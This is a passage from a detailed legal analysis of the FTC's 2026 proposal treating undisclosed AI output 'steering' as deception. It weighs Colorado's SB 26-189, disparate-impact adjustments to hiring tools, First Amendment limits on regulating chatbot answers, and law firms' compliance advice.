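Most of the FTC's critics have the bad-data case in mind. The attorneys general argue that the agency wrongly assumes a model's outputs are neutral until someone interferes with them. Developers shape outputs when they choose the training data and again when they fine-tune the model, so correcting for bias in the data is a normal part of making the product work. The attorneys general mention a genetics tool trained on a large but racially uniform group, which gave less accurate results for patients who weren't white.

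The law firm ZwillGen's *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026) makes the same point with facial recognition. Developers trained early systems mostly on white men's faces, so the systems worked well for white men but badly for many other people. According to the firm, better training data has since made them work equally well for everyone. But the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law says that some facial recognition still performs worse on Black and Asian people and on women. Either way, better data makes a system more accurate for the people it used to work badly for, without making it less accurate for anyone else.

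The ACLU cites a LinkedIn algorithm that recommended men over women because men looked for jobs more aggressively, which had nothing to do with their qualifications. If a vendor removes a signal like that, its tool should get better at finding people who can do the job.

Odette Williamson, who directs racial justice advocacy at the National Consumer Law Center, says in the group's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* that testing systems and removing bias "make systems more accurate, not less". The group also accuses the FTC of claiming that any attempt to address bias makes a system less accurate. That overstates the FTC's position, since the agency objects to changes that a company hides and that users wouldn't expect. But the FTC invited the misunderstanding by using the avoidance of disparate impact as an example of lost accuracy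 and never mentioning that correcting bias might improve a system.

The Lawyers' Committee calls bias "itself a source of inaccurate AI outputs". It describes a tenant-screening system that approves white applicants and rejects similarly situated Black applicants, and says it would be bizarre to call a company deceptive for trying to fix this. It would be, but describing the applicants as "similarly situated" assumes that the Black applicants were just as likely to be good tenants. The landlord, like the warehouse, would have difficulty finding out whether that is true.

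The Lawyers' Committee also doubts that these systems can reliably predict people's behaviour. If it is right, an adjustment reduces accuracy much less than the FTC fears, since a tool that is barely better than random selection has little accuracy to lose. A vendor who advertises accurate predictions would then be deceiving employers whether or not it adjusts anything, and the FTC could bring that case under its ordinary approach to false performance claims.

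These arguments show that reducing bias doesn't always reduce accuracy, but some of the critics claim that it never does. The attorneys general write that none of the changes companies make to comply with the law reduces accuracy, but the post-processing studies contradict this. Facial recognition is also an unusually favourable example, because anyone can check whether a photograph matches a person. There is no comparable way to check whether a rejected applicant would have been a good warehouse worker.

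### Why a vendor might even out the numbers anyway

The best answer to the critics is that liability for disparate impact gives companies a reason to equalise results without finding out why they differ. A plaintiff can see that the tool picked 200 people from A and 120 from B, but she can't easily tell whether agency work explains the gap, and the vendor may not know either. Looking for the cause takes time and might turn up nothing, while lowering B's cutoff takes an afternoon and immediately shrinks the visible disparity.

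The FTC made a version of this argument a month after it published the AI proposal. It announced on 7 August that it would stop bringing disparate-impact claims, according to Husch Blackwell's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact and Unfair Discrimination Enforcement* (2026). The FTC's *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and "Unfair Discrimination" Claims* says that the only reliable protection against such claims is to balance results by race and other characteristics. It quotes Justice Antonin Scalia, who wrote in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) that disparate-impact rules "place a racial thumb on the scales". It also lists the four-fifths rule among "suspect methodologies" for measuring disparities. Unlike the AI proposal, this statement says that it does not preempt state law.

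This is a more persuasive account of the pressure on vendors than anything commenters have quoted from the AI proposal, but it leaves out a defense the vendor could raise. By the FTC's own description, a disparate-impact claim succeeds only against a practice that is "otherwise unjustified by a legitimate rationale". If the gap is real, the vendor could justify the original cutoff in court by showing that its tool finds 80% of the qualified people in each group.

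The FTC replies that this defence often provides little protection in practice, and cites commentary that many employers act as if they didn't have it. That may be true of employers who can't show that their criteria predict performance. A vendor with good evidence has a stronger defence, and one without such evidence can't be very confident that its original tool was accurate. Setting cutoffs by race also exposes a vendor to lawsuits from rejected applicants in group A. The vendor's safest course is probably to look for bad data first and, if it finds none, to keep the evidence that the tool works equally well for both groups.

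Neither side has much evidence about how many vendors would take that course. The Lawyers' Committee notes that the FTC doesn't cite any example of a company deceiving a consumer while trying to comply with civil rights law or state AI rules. But the critics haven't shown that vendors usually look for the cause of a disparity before they remove it.

Repealing section 6-1-1707 wouldn't end the pressure, because federal employment law also covers disparate impact, under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act. American Banker's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (2026) points out that neither an agency nor the President can repeal that part of the law. Private plaintiffs can still sue, and some sue vendors. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a man rejected for more than a hundred jobs sued the company whose software had screened his applications. A federal court in California let his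 disparate-impact claims proceed in 2024, two years before Colorado passed SB 26-189.

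## A chatbot's answer and the First Amendment

In the FTC's most specific example of steering, a chatbot answers a question and its developer wants to correct "historical injustices". Nobody gets or loses a job because of the answer, so Colorado's law matters much less here than it did for the warehouse's hiring tool. The First Amendment, which bars the government from abridging freedom of speech, is much more relevant.

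Suppose a student asks a general-purpose chatbot whether the New Deal, President Franklin Roosevelt's economic programme of the 1930s, ended the Great Depression. Economists and historians still disagree about this. The developer has told the model, in unpublished guidelines, to present the New Deal favourably. The chatbot replies that the New Deal ended the Depression and explains why.

### Whether Colorado's law covers the answer

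SB 26-189 almost certainly doesn't cover a chatbot's answer to a student's question about Roosevelt. The law regulates systems that materially influence consequential decisions about people, and nobody is deciding anything about the student. If a university used the same chatbot to score her application essay, the law could cover the score, but it still wouldn't govern what the chatbot tells people about Roosevelt.

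The law also gives the developer no reason to write the guideline, because the developer can't be liable under section 6-1-1707 for a flattering account of the New Deal. Rozen and Godoy reported in *US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law* (Reuters, 2026) that the FTC's warning extends to companies that train chatbots to avoid responses that discriminate against specific groups. A developer may have commercial or moral reasons for such training, but SB 26-189 doesn't require it for a conversation about history.

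The Cato Institute says SB 26-189 would force companies to train their models in a particular way, add caveats to outputs, or withhold outputs that might contribute to discrimination. Cato argues this would violate developers' right to speak and users' right to receive information. The enacted text contains none of these duties, and the xAI lawsuit that Cato cites challenged the earlier law. Cato's objection would be a good one against a state law that did dictate how chatbots discuss history.

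The ACLU thinks the Constitution treats the hiring tool and the chatbot differently, because deciding whom to hire is conduct, which states may regulate, while deciding what a chatbot says about public issues is usually expression. The ACLU relies on *Pittsburgh Press* (1973), in which the Supreme Court let a city stop a newspaper from sorting job adverts into columns for men and women, because discrimination in hiring was illegal commercial activity.

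The distinction between a hiring tool and a chatbot's answer isn't perfectly clear, since a hiring score also communicates a prediction about an applicant. But the government already polices the accuracy of some statements about individuals. The ACLU mentions the FTC's case against RealPage, whose screening tool wrongly linked some prospective tenants to criminal records, and notes that courts have repeatedly upheld the credit reporting law behind that case. So Colorado regulates the hiring tool, where the First Amendment offers developers little protection, but not the chatbot's answer, which is probably well protected.

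### Adverts for a chatbot and the chatbot's own answers

Whether the FTC could punish the New Deal answer depends largely on whether a court treats it as commercial speech. The Supreme Court has described commercial speech as speech, such as an advert, that does no more than propose a commercial transaction. It gets less protection than other speech, and under *Central Hudson* (1980) it gets none if it is misleading, which is why the FTC can stop a company from lying about its washing machines.

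In *Bolger v. Youngs Drug Products* (1983), a condom manufacturer wanted to mail pamphlets about contraception and venereal disease. The Court treated the pamphlets as commercial speech because they were advertisements, referred to a product and served the company's economic interests. It said none of these facts would have been enough alone. The New Deal answer has at most one of these features, serving the developer's economic interests, because the developer earns money from subscriptions. Newspapers do too, and their articles aren't commercial speech.

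Szóka and colleagues argue from *Bolger* that the FTC has no jurisdiction over speech unless it proves an economic motive, and that the FTC was therefore wrong to call a company's motives irrelevant. They read too much into the case, since the Court expressly declined to require every feature it had relied on, of which economic motive was one. The FTC's remark was also about a company's motives for distorting its chatbot's outputs. A developer may slant an answer out of conviction and still advertise the chatbot to make money.

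Some answers are commercial. If the student asked which laptop to buy and the chatbot recommended one because its manufacturer had paid, the FTC could treat the answer as a hidden advert. Szóka and colleagues accept this and point out that the FTC told search engines in 2013 to distinguish paid results from ordinary ones.

The FTC has also brought cases over adverts for books. In *Rodale Press* (1967), it challenged a publisher's claims that *The Health Finder* would give readers the answer to any health problem. The agency said it was judging the advertising, not the truth of anything in the book.

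A federal court in Maryland applied the same distinction in *FTC v. Agora Financial* (2020), a case about a book that recommended a diabetes treatment. The court found that the FTC could pursue two claims in the publisher's adverts. One was that the treatment had nothing to do with changing one's diet, although part of it was entirely about diet. The other was that science had proved the treatment could reverse diabetes in 28 days, although nobody had tested this. The court refused to judge the book's untested medical theories, which it left to debate among qualified professionals.

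Sometimes an advert can't be separated from the content so easily. In 2004, the campaign group MoveOn asked the FTC to investigate whether Fox News's slogan "Fair and Balanced" was deceptive. Timothy Muris, then the FTC's chairman, declined because the agency would have had to evaluate Fox's news coverage. According to Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026), he called this a task that the First Amendment leaves to the American people.

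The Fox slogan was an advert, but that didn't settle the matter. It differs from the diabetes claims in how someone would check it. A reader can open the book and see whether it discusses diet. To decide whether Fox was balanced, the FTC would have needed its own view of what balanced news looks like.

### What the cases say about AI outputs

Commenters rely most on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about Florida and Texas laws that restricted how large social media platforms moderate posts. Texas wanted to correct what it saw as a bias against conservatives. The Supreme Court said that platforms engage in expression when they choose which posts to display and how, and that it isn't the government's job to "un-bias" private speech. It didn't finally decide whether either law was valid, because the lower courts hadn't examined everything the laws covered.

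ICLE argues that AI developers make similar editorial choices when they select training material and set policies for outputs. The argument is persuasive for the New Deal guideline, since people at the company decided what view the chatbot should present, but less persuasive for answers that nobody chose. The majority in *Moody* said it wasn't addressing feeds that respond only to users' behaviour, without independent standards for content. A chatbot that praises the New Deal merely because users rated such answers highly looks more like one of those feeds.

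Justice Amy Coney Barrett raised a related doubt in her concurrence, asking whether a human being has made an expressive choice when a platform's owners let an AI tool decide what counts as hateful. ICLE quotes her test, that a function must be "inherently expressive", and thinks AI developers easily meet it. If she is right to be cautious, the First Amendment gives more protection to deliberate steering, which the FTC objects to most, than to an accidental slant.

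*Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011) bears on whether interactive software can be speech at all. The Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to children, holding that the basic principles of free speech don't change when a new medium appears. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF stress that a game's content, like a chatbot's, varies with what the user does. However, a game's designers usually write its dialogue in advance, while a student who asks a chatbot about the New Deal may get an answer that nobody at the developer has seen. *Brown* also concerned a restriction on the games themselves, and it doesn't protect a company that lies about a game's content.

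*United States v. Alvarez* (2012) matters if the chatbot's answer is false. The government had prosecuted a man under a law against lying about military medals after he claimed at a public meeting to have received the Congressional Medal of Honor. The Supreme Court struck the law down and rejected the idea that false statements in general lack First Amendment protection. ICLE says the Court applied strict scrutiny, the most demanding constitutional test, but only four justices did. Two others struck the law down under a more lenient test. Even so, the case makes it hard for the FTC to punish an answer about history simply because it is wrong.

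Fraud is one of the exceptions *Alvarez* left in place. ICLE cites *Madigan v. Telemarketing Associates* (2003) for the rule that the government can't avoid the First Amendment by labelling a case "fraud". But in that case the Court let Illinois pursue fundraisers who had allegedly misled donors about how much of their money would reach a charity, even though asking for donations is fully protected speech.

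The Court stressed that the state had to prove more than that a statement was false. Among other things, it had to prove that the fundraisers knew it was false. The FTC doesn't normally have to prove knowledge under Section 5. It could probably apply its usual standard to a false advert for the chatbot, but it would need much stronger proof to act against the chatbot's answer.

The search-engine rulings come from trial courts, so they don't bind other courts. In *Search King v. Google* (2003), a company sued Google over its ranking, and a court in Oklahoma held that search results are opinions about the significance of websites. In *Zhang v. Baidu* (2014), pro-democracy activists sued a Chinese search engine for censoring their work in its results. A court in New York held that applying the state's public-accommodations law would interfere with the company's editorial discretion.

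These cases fit the New Deal answer reasonably well, because there is no single correct ranking of websites and perhaps no single correct view of the New Deal. They fit less well if the chatbot adds that unemployment fell every year from 1933 to 1940. That is an error, not an opinion, because unemployment rose sharply in 1938. Neither court had to decide whether a search company could lie in its advertising about how it produced its results.

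The ACLU cites *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025) and *Babylon Bee v. Lopez* (2026), in which federal courts in California and Hawaii protected political speech made with AI. Those cases involved people using AI to express themselves, so they leave open whether a developer speaks through its chatbot. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida said she wasn't prepared to hold at that early stage that a chatbot's output was speech.

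ICLE and the EFF group have a second argument that doesn't depend on who the speaker is. The First Amendment also protects people's right to receive information. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made people ask the post office in writing before it would deliver foreign communist propaganda. The student could claim a right to read the chatbot's answer even if the chatbot's maker had no right to produce it. That claim would help against an order to change the answer, but much less against a demand for disclosure, since the student would still get the answer and would learn something about where it came from.

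### Viewpoint discrimination and vagueness

The commenters' most serious charge is that the FTC is targeting one political side. First Amendment law is especially strict about viewpoint discrimination, which is the government restricting speech because of the opinion it expresses. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF point out that the proposal's examples concern correcting "historical injustices" and pursuing "so-called 'equity'", and that the purchasing order behind it opposes ideas such as systemic racism and unconscious bias.

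The FTC could reply that its rule is neutral, because its warning about developers who pursue "their own or their employees' political agendas" covers agendas of any kind. A secret guideline to say that the New Deal prolonged the Depression would be steering just as much as one favourable to the New Deal.

The FTC's choice of examples makes this reply less convincing. According to CyberScoop's *The FTC wants to regulate AI for ideological bias*, Anthropic appears more than half a dozen times in the proposal's footnotes, often as an example of ideological bias. Grok appears only in an advert, although Elon Musk has publicly admitted to intervening when its answers upset him. The EFF says that neither the FTC nor the rest of the administration has ever investigated xAI over this. FTC investigations are usually confidential, so one may have happened without the EFF knowing, but a company accused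 of steering its chatbot's answers could still use the difference in treatment to argue that the agency had singled it out.

The proposal's supporters may make the problem worse for the FTC. The America First Legal Foundation, founded by the White House adviser Stephen Miller, urged the agency to adopt the proposal in full. CyberScoop quotes its complaint that leading models treat liberal values "as though they are objective, neutral positions rooted in truth". The group argues that this is deceptive because the companies' adverts wouldn't lead consumers to expect such a slant. But if the FTC brought a case because a chatbot's answers were too liberal, it would be judging the viewpoint of those answers.

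Vagueness is a separate objection. Speakers who can't tell what the law forbids will avoid saying lawful things, so courts require rules that affect speech to be especially precise. The Cato Institute asks how the FTC would distinguish a political agenda from a hallucination, and whether an answer that favours one view but gives strong evidence for it is distorted or accurate. The New Deal developer might say that its guideline reflects the best research, but it couldn't know in advance whether the FTC would agree.

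A person can dislike a chatbot's answer without being deceived by it, so Cato overstates the FTC's policy when it says a chatbot would have to satisfy every political group. Developers still have a problem, though, because most guidelines on contested history reflect some judgment that a critic could call ideological.

### Compelled disclosure

The FTC lets companies avoid liability by disclosing information, but requiring someone to speak can also violate the First Amendment. In *Zauderer* (1985), the Supreme Court allowed states to require "purely factual and uncontroversial" information in advertising. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), it refused to extend that rule to a California law that made pregnancy centres post notices about the availability of abortion.

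The FTC wants developers to disclose more than facts about their products. The New Deal developer may sincerely believe that its guideline makes the answers more accurate, but Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF object that the developer would have to describe its own values as contrary to accuracy. The ACLU cites *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), in which an appeals court ruled against a California law that would have required social media companies to report their policies on controversial categories of speech.

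Techdirt gives the example of Truthly, a chatbot that openly promotes a Catholic worldview and promises to tell users the truth. Techdirt warns that the FTC could charge its maker with false advertising for producing religious answers. That seems unlikely, since few people who choose a Catholic chatbot would be surprised by Catholic answers. But the example shows a problem with the required wording, because Truthly's maker presumably doesn't think that its faith competes with the truth, and the government can't make it say that it does.

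The FTC might answer that it isn't compelling anyone to speak, because a company can stop promising accuracy. That answer works for an express promise but not for the implied promise that the FTC finds in the nature of the product. A developer that deleted every express promise from its website would still have to publish a disclaimer or abandon the guideline.

The developer could publish the guideline itself and let users decide whether it distorts the answers. This would be a better form of disclosure because it would tell the student more than a warning that the chatbot was biased. The EFF group thinks a law requiring companies to disclose their system prompts might be constitutional, because the text already exists and a company wouldn't have to take a position on it. They cite a 2026 study in which 89% of participants supported some transparency of this kind. OpenAI already publishes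 its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave.

### Informal pressure on developers

The developer might never get to make any of these arguments in court, because deleting a paragraph about the New Deal is far cheaper than going through an FTC investigation. The EFF group calls this jawboning, which means that officials use the threat of government action to get private companies to change what they say.

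They rely on *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). A Rhode Island commission had sent book distributors lists of titles it considered unsuitable for young people and reminded them that they could be prosecuted. The commission couldn't ban a book, but the Supreme Court held that its informal pressure was unconstitutional. The FTC's proposal is less direct, since it doesn't list forbidden answers or order anyone to remove them. It therefore seems premature for the EFF group to call it a prior restraint, a restriction imposed before anyone speaks. A letter from the FTC to the developer complaining about its New Deal answer would be much closer to *Bantam Books*.

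The FTC has already sent a letter of roughly that kind. According to the Cato Institute, it warned Apple News in February 2026 that its selection of news could deceive users. Techdirt's *andrew ferguson*, a page of highly critical stories about the FTC's chairman, reports that in May 2026 a federal court found that the FTC's investigation of a transgender health nonprofit violated the First Amendment. The FTC sued the group the following month. These examples make it more reasonable for a developer to worry about an investigation, even if the developer expects to win in court.

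Senators Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, introduced the JAWBONE Act in June 2026. It would let AI providers sue federal officials who coerce them into changing what their systems generate.

### Testing the FTC's likely reply

The FTC would probably reply that it polices what companies tell their customers, and that the Constitution doesn't protect misleading commercial statements. It made a similar argument in *Agora*, where it said it wanted to regulate the adverts for the book, not the book. The rule on misleading statements is sound, but whether it helps the FTC depends on what the chatbot's developer promised.

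If the developer advertised that it gives its model no instructions about political or historical topics, the guideline would make that claim false. The FTC could prove this from the company's own documents without taking any position on the New Deal, much as the court in Maryland could see that the diabetes book discussed diet. The First Amendment would probably not stop the FTC from winning this case. The ACLU says it welcomes FTC cases over deceptive marketing of AI models.

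If the developer had instead called its chatbot "truth-seeking", the FTC would have to show that a favourable view of the New Deal isn't a sincere attempt at the truth, which would put it in the position that Muris avoided with Fox. Szóka and colleagues cite *Prager University v. Google* (2020), in which an appeals court dismissed a claim that YouTube had misrepresented its commitment to free speech, holding that YouTube's lofty statements were opinion or puffery. A court would probably say the same of "truth-seeking".

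The hardest case is a developer that makes no specific promise but knowingly tells its model to state a falsehood. For example, an employee might write in an internal message that unemployment rose in 1938 but the chatbot should say it fell. The FTC could argue that anyone who sells a tool for answering questions implicitly promises not to make it give answers they know are false. The agency wouldn't need to settle any dispute among historians, and the message would show that the company knew the answer was false.

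Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF would compare the developer to a newspaper. Few people would want the FTC to punish a newspaper for knowingly misreporting 1938 unemployment figures, even though its readers also pay for accurate information. The FTC would need to explain why a chatbot is different, perhaps because users ask it for a personal answer and can't see any editorial line. A court might accept that explanation but would have to go further than any case the commenters cite.

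If the FTC won, it could order the developer to stop making the false claim, and perhaps to disclose the facts that made it false. An order to give the student a different answer about the New Deal would be much harder to defend.

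## What law firms told companies to do

Law firms began writing to clients about the proposed statement within about a week of its release. They usually advised companies to prepare for Colorado's law anyway. Arnold & Porter's 23 July advisory reported the FTC's view that Section 5 may preempt even the narrowed SB 26-189, and said this left the statute's status uncertain. But it told companies serving Colorado consumers to expect the law to apply to them from 1 January 2027. McDonald Hopkins' *The FTC wants your AI to tell the truth* (2026) similarly warns companies not to base their compliance strategy on preemption alone.

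The advice makes sense because wrongly ignoring Colorado's law costs much more than complying unnecessarily. Suppose the warehouse company with the screening tool decides that federal law overrides Colorado's and sends applicants no notices. If a court disagrees, the company could owe up to $20,000 per violation. It would probably also lose the 60 days that Colorado gives companies to fix a problem, because it skipped the notices knowingly. If it sends the notices and a court later strikes the law down, it has wasted only the money it spent on them.

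This advice comes from firms that sell the compliance work they recommend, and none of it is a ruling. BCLP's *Ctrl + Alt + Deceive?* (2026), for example, ends by offering its team's help. Readers can check a firm's description of the duties under Colorado's law against the enacted text. They have more reason to discount a firm's warning that nearly every company is at risk from the FTC, because the warning is a prediction and can bring the firm work.

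### A weak instrument and a new subject

BCLP plays down the proposal's legal force. The FTC could have ordered companies to hand over information, started a formal rulemaking or sued someone, but it chose a policy statement and issued only a draft. BCLP notes that the agency published its policy statements on unfair competition in 2022, drug patent listings in 2023 and children's privacy in 2026 without first seeking comments on a draft. The firm speculates that the FTC may lack AI expertise after staff left its Office of Technology, or may be trying a new method. A more likely explanation is that the agency wanted its preemption claim to carry more weight in court, since TechFreedom had told it in March that consultation would help.

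Frankfurt Kurnit (2026) agrees that the proposal creates no new obligations by itself. But BCLP thinks the proposal shows where the FTC's priorities are heading, and the agency doesn't need a final statement to open an investigation under Section 5.

Steptoe considers the proposal a significant new theory of deception because it covers how a company designs and optimises its model, not only what the company claims about its product. Covington's blog Inside Privacy draws a similar contrast with the FTC's earlier AI cases, such as the one against DoNotPay. The design alone wouldn't be illegal, though, because the FTC would still have to show that the company misled consumers about it.

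### Companies that build on someone else's model

The FTC describes its proposal in the Federal Register as applying Section 5 to companies that "market" AI systems. Several law firms expect the FTC's theory to cover many more companies. BCLP thinks it extends to virtually any company whose AI tool generates output for end users. Spencer Fane thinks it may apply to any company that makes significant use of consumer-facing AI, including one that relies on another company's model.

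In a blog post of 24 July, Arnold & Porter says that companies that fine-tune a model, which means training a finished model further for a particular purpose, arguably face enforcement risk even if they can't control many features of the underlying model.

Suppose a tax-preparation company fine-tunes a leading model to answer customers' questions and secretly trains it to exaggerate the chance of an audit, because the company sells audit insurance. The FTC would have a strong case without needing a new theory about ideology. The company chose the hidden objective, and customers who believed the answers might buy insurance they didn't need.

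The case is harder if the tax company did nothing wrong itself but the model's original developer built in a slant and didn't disclose it. The tax company's ignorance might not protect it, because the FTC doesn't normally have to prove knowledge under Section 5. The company's own advertising would also matter a lot. If it promised "impartial answers to every tax question", it would need some basis for saying so. It would be in a better position if it had promised only to help customers find the right form.

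The warehouse company fits the FTC's description less closely, since it uses an AI tool but doesn't sell one. Arnold & Porter still thinks the proposal is relevant to downstream customers, because it leaves open how disclosures should account for changes those customers make to a system.

Spencer Fane suggests treating the model as a supplier risk. To do that, the tax company could ask the developer to state in the contract what objectives it trained the model to pursue, and to give notice when they change. SB 26-189 already requires the warehouse company's vendor to describe the tool's limitations and report changes likely to affect its outputs. The tax company's chatbot probably falls outside that law, so the company would have to negotiate for the same information, and a small company may have little leverage over a leading developer.

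### ZwillGen's objection to the premise

ZwillGen is the most critical of these firms. It argues that the FTC misunderstands how developers build models. Like the state attorneys general, it also argues that there is no neutral model to distort. Before training and adjustment, a language model only predicts likely text, so any accuracy it has comes from what the firm calls "design choices (or 'steering') all the way down".

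To show that many questions have no single best answer, ZwillGen asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to name the three most influential Americans of the 20th century. All three chatbots chose Franklin Roosevelt and Martin Luther King, but ChatGPT added Albert Einstein, while Claude and Gemini added Henry Ford.

The firm thinks the FTC's test is hard to apply even to questions that have a right answer. It cites research in which a model could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but often failed when asked who her son was. Every developer has to decide how uncertain a model must be before it declines to answer. If the model guesses more often, users get more answers, but more of them are wrong, so the developer is deliberately trading accuracy for something else users want.

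ZwillGen's argument would defeat a rule against departing from a model's natural state, but the FTC's theory depends on whether a company pursued an objective that users wouldn't expect. Most users probably expect a chatbot to guess sometimes, but they don't expect its developer to inflate the death toll from nuclear accidents. A developer that did so would know which answers it had changed. ZwillGen's argument is stronger for contested or open-ended questions, where the FTC would have trouble showing that an answer was worse.

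It also means that a company can't defend itself by proving that its model is neutral. ZwillGen would prefer the FTC to use its established approach of asking what a company claimed about its system and whether it has evidence for the claim. The firm suggests that the risk management framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal standards agency, shows what such evidence looks like for AI.

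### Steps for a developer and a deployer

The firms' checklists overlap a good deal, although some focus on Colorado and others on the FTC. The table combines their advice and compares each step with what the two laws require.

| Step | Who does it | Under SB 26-189 | Under the FTC's theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| List the systems used in covered decisions | Deployer | Shows where the duties apply | Helps find systems that need review |
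| Document intended and unsuitable uses | Developer | Required, and limits liability for misuse | Helps keep marketing claims realistic |
| Record what changed in the outputs and why | Developer | Requires changelogs and notice of some changes | Supplies evidence of the company's purpose |
| Compare marketing with the system's real objectives | Both | Not required | Central to avoiding deception |
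| Disclose competing objectives prominently | Both | Not required in this form | The FTC's condition for steering |
| Prepare notices, data correction and human review | Deployer | Required | Compatible, but doesn't cure a misleading claim |

Arnold & Porter tells deployers to begin by listing their tools, including those not sold as AI. A warehouse company, for example, might remember its screening software but forget a fixed points formula that its seasonal hiring team has used for years. The firm advises dealing with employment decisions first, because Connecticut's new law also regulates AI in employment.

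The company can then write its notices, prepare a template notice for people it turns down and choose the staff who will review those decisions. Arnold & Porter expects that businesses with a privacy programme can adapt parts of it. For instance, a team that already answers requests for personal data could handle applicants' requests to correct their records. Human review and the notices after an adverse outcome would be new work for most of these businesses.

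The firm stresses that developers should keep records. A developer is liable under section 6-1-1707 only for uses it intended or promoted, so how it describes those uses may determine whether it has to pay. It should also be able to show that it changed its outputs for "disclosed, legitimate reasons" and not to quietly work around Colorado's law.

The vendor that corrected its tool to count agency work could do this easily. It would record that the tool had missed relevant experience, that the vendor fixed the error and that accuracy rose in testing. Sending the same explanation to the warehouse company would help the vendor meet its duty under Colorado's law to report significant changes, and the FTC would have no concealment to object to.

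A record doesn't help a vendor whose reasons are bad. If the vendor secretly lowered group B's cutoff to make a lawsuit less likely, an honest note of that decision would be strong evidence against the vendor for the FTC, and perhaps for a rejected applicant in group A. McDonald Hopkins suggests asking whether an adjustment hides a problem instead of fixing it. That is a good question to ask before changing the tool, while the vendor can still look for bad data.

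The advice on marketing mainly concerns the FTC. Spencer Fane recommends that companies list the goals their systems prioritise, compare those goals with what they tell consumers, and decide whether any gap needs a prominent disclosure. Steptoe advises companies to identify competing objectives in their internal documents, such as accuracy, fairness and explainability.

Sheppard Mullin similarly recommends auditing a model's outputs as well as the company's claims about them, according to PYMNTS's *FTC Puts AI Developers at Center of Regulatory Crossfire*. In an article reposted by the National Law Review (2026), the firm also tells companies to check that their systems work as their disclosures describe.

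Auditing the outputs is also useful, because the marketing team and the engineers may both be wrong about what a system does. A vendor might believe its tool ignores age, then discover in testing that it lowers people's scores for having graduated long ago.

If the comparison reveals a gap, the company can change the system, the advert or the disclosure. *FTC Proposes Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), on Troutman Pepper Locke's blog Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, suggests reviewing product descriptions and the screens new users see, as well as the terms of service. Reed Smith (2026) emphasises that companies would have to repeat the disclosure.

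The Colorado notices wouldn't inform the warehouse company that its vendor had adjusted the scores. The company could satisfy part of SB 26-189 with a link telling applicants that it uses automated technology, but the vendor would have to explain the adjustment to the company separately, and more clearly than Colorado requires.

### Where the firms still see risk

Most firms recommend disclosure as the way to comply with both laws, but they don't know how much is enough. Arnold & Porter asks whether an AI company could simply say that it designs its outputs to comply with the law, including anti-discrimination law, and finds no clear answer. It also asks how often a notice would have to appear and how a company could explain technical behaviour without overwhelming people.

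If the vendor had given up accuracy, a general statement about legal compliance would probably be too vague. An employer would learn little from it about a separate cutoff for group B, and might already assume that any lawful tool complies with anti-discrimination law.

Troutman Pepper Locke and McDonald Hopkins both call disclosure a "safe harbor", which usually means guaranteed protection from liability for anyone who meets set conditions. The FTC's offer is less certain. It would judge each disclosure by the overall impression, and its statement would not stop a court from judging the disclosure differently.

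Sheppard Mullin describes the remaining risk as a dilemma for developers. According to PYMNTS's report of the analysis, a developer that modifies outputs to avoid liability under state discrimination law could face a federal deception claim, while one that leaves them unchanged could face state enforcement or private lawsuits. This overstates the risk for a developer that can fix bad data, justify its original scores with evidence, or make a lawful change and tell its customers. The dilemma is more realistic for a developer that can't find out why its results are uneven, because it can't fix the cause or defend the scores with much confidence.

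PYMNTS is also wrong to say the proposal is moving through "the rulemaking process", because even a final version would be a policy statement, not a rule.

Many lenders look for disparate impact in their credit decisions and try to reduce it. Ballard Spahr's blog, Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), warns that lenders and their AI vendors will need to consider whether bias testing and output adjustments could count as suppressing accuracy.

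The warning is reasonable for adjustments but goes too far for testing. Comparing approval rates doesn't change a bank's scores, so it can't make them less accurate. If banks stopped testing because they feared the FTC, they would lose a way to find errors that make their models less accurate, and they would know less about their exposure under state discrimination laws.

The blog also says the FTC is more lenient about hallucinations than another federal regulator, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, was. In 2023 the bureau said that a bank may break the law when its chatbot gives wrong information on something the law requires to be accurate. The blog describes the FTC's approach as consistent with the administration's cautious optimism about AI in finance, but says it doesn't completely remove the concern. A bank could satisfy the FTC that it hadn't steered its chatbot and still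 be liable for what the chatbot told a customer about a loan.

Some firms also worry about future political changes. Spencer Fane warns that a later administration could use the FTC's reasoning against other state laws. Frankfurt Kurnit expects less continuity at the agency because the President can now remove commissioners at will, which makes them likely to follow his priorities more closely. The firm compares the proposal to earlier efforts to make social media platforms publish their moderation rules and apply them consistently.

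Neither firm can know how a later FTC would behave, but their predictions are a good reason not to redesign a product around the current commissioners' politics. A vendor that stopped checking for bias to please this FTC might have to explain that decision to the next one. Accurate claims and a clear account of any adjustment would be easier to defend to either commission.

Arnold & Porter says some companies may welcome the FTC's theory as an argument against the growing number of state AI laws. The firm expects uncertainty at least until a court tests the theory, and reminds companies whose systems have effects abroad that they must also follow foreign laws.

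### What changed after July

All of these firms wrote before the comment period closed on 31 July. Spencer Fane told clients to plan for the FTC to finish the statement by autumn, but no final version had appeared by early December. The FTC's August announcement that it would stop bringing disparate-impact claims did not change state law, so the advice to prepare for Colorado's law still applied.

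Colorado's own rules have become the more urgent uncertainty. Arnold & Porter had urged companies to track the attorney general's rulemaking, which will settle details such as when an output materially influences a decision. In October, Crenshaw complained on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that businesses would not see final rules until shortly before 1 January. He asked for at least twelve months after their publication, a grace period or, failing that, a staged start. He also objected that the state hadn't published an estimate of compliance costs.

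The complaint about timing is fair as it applies to the details of notices and human review, because a company can't settle those until it knows the rules. It is less persuasive for the rest of the work. The warehouse company could already list its systems and ask its vendor for documents, because those steps depend mostly on the statute.

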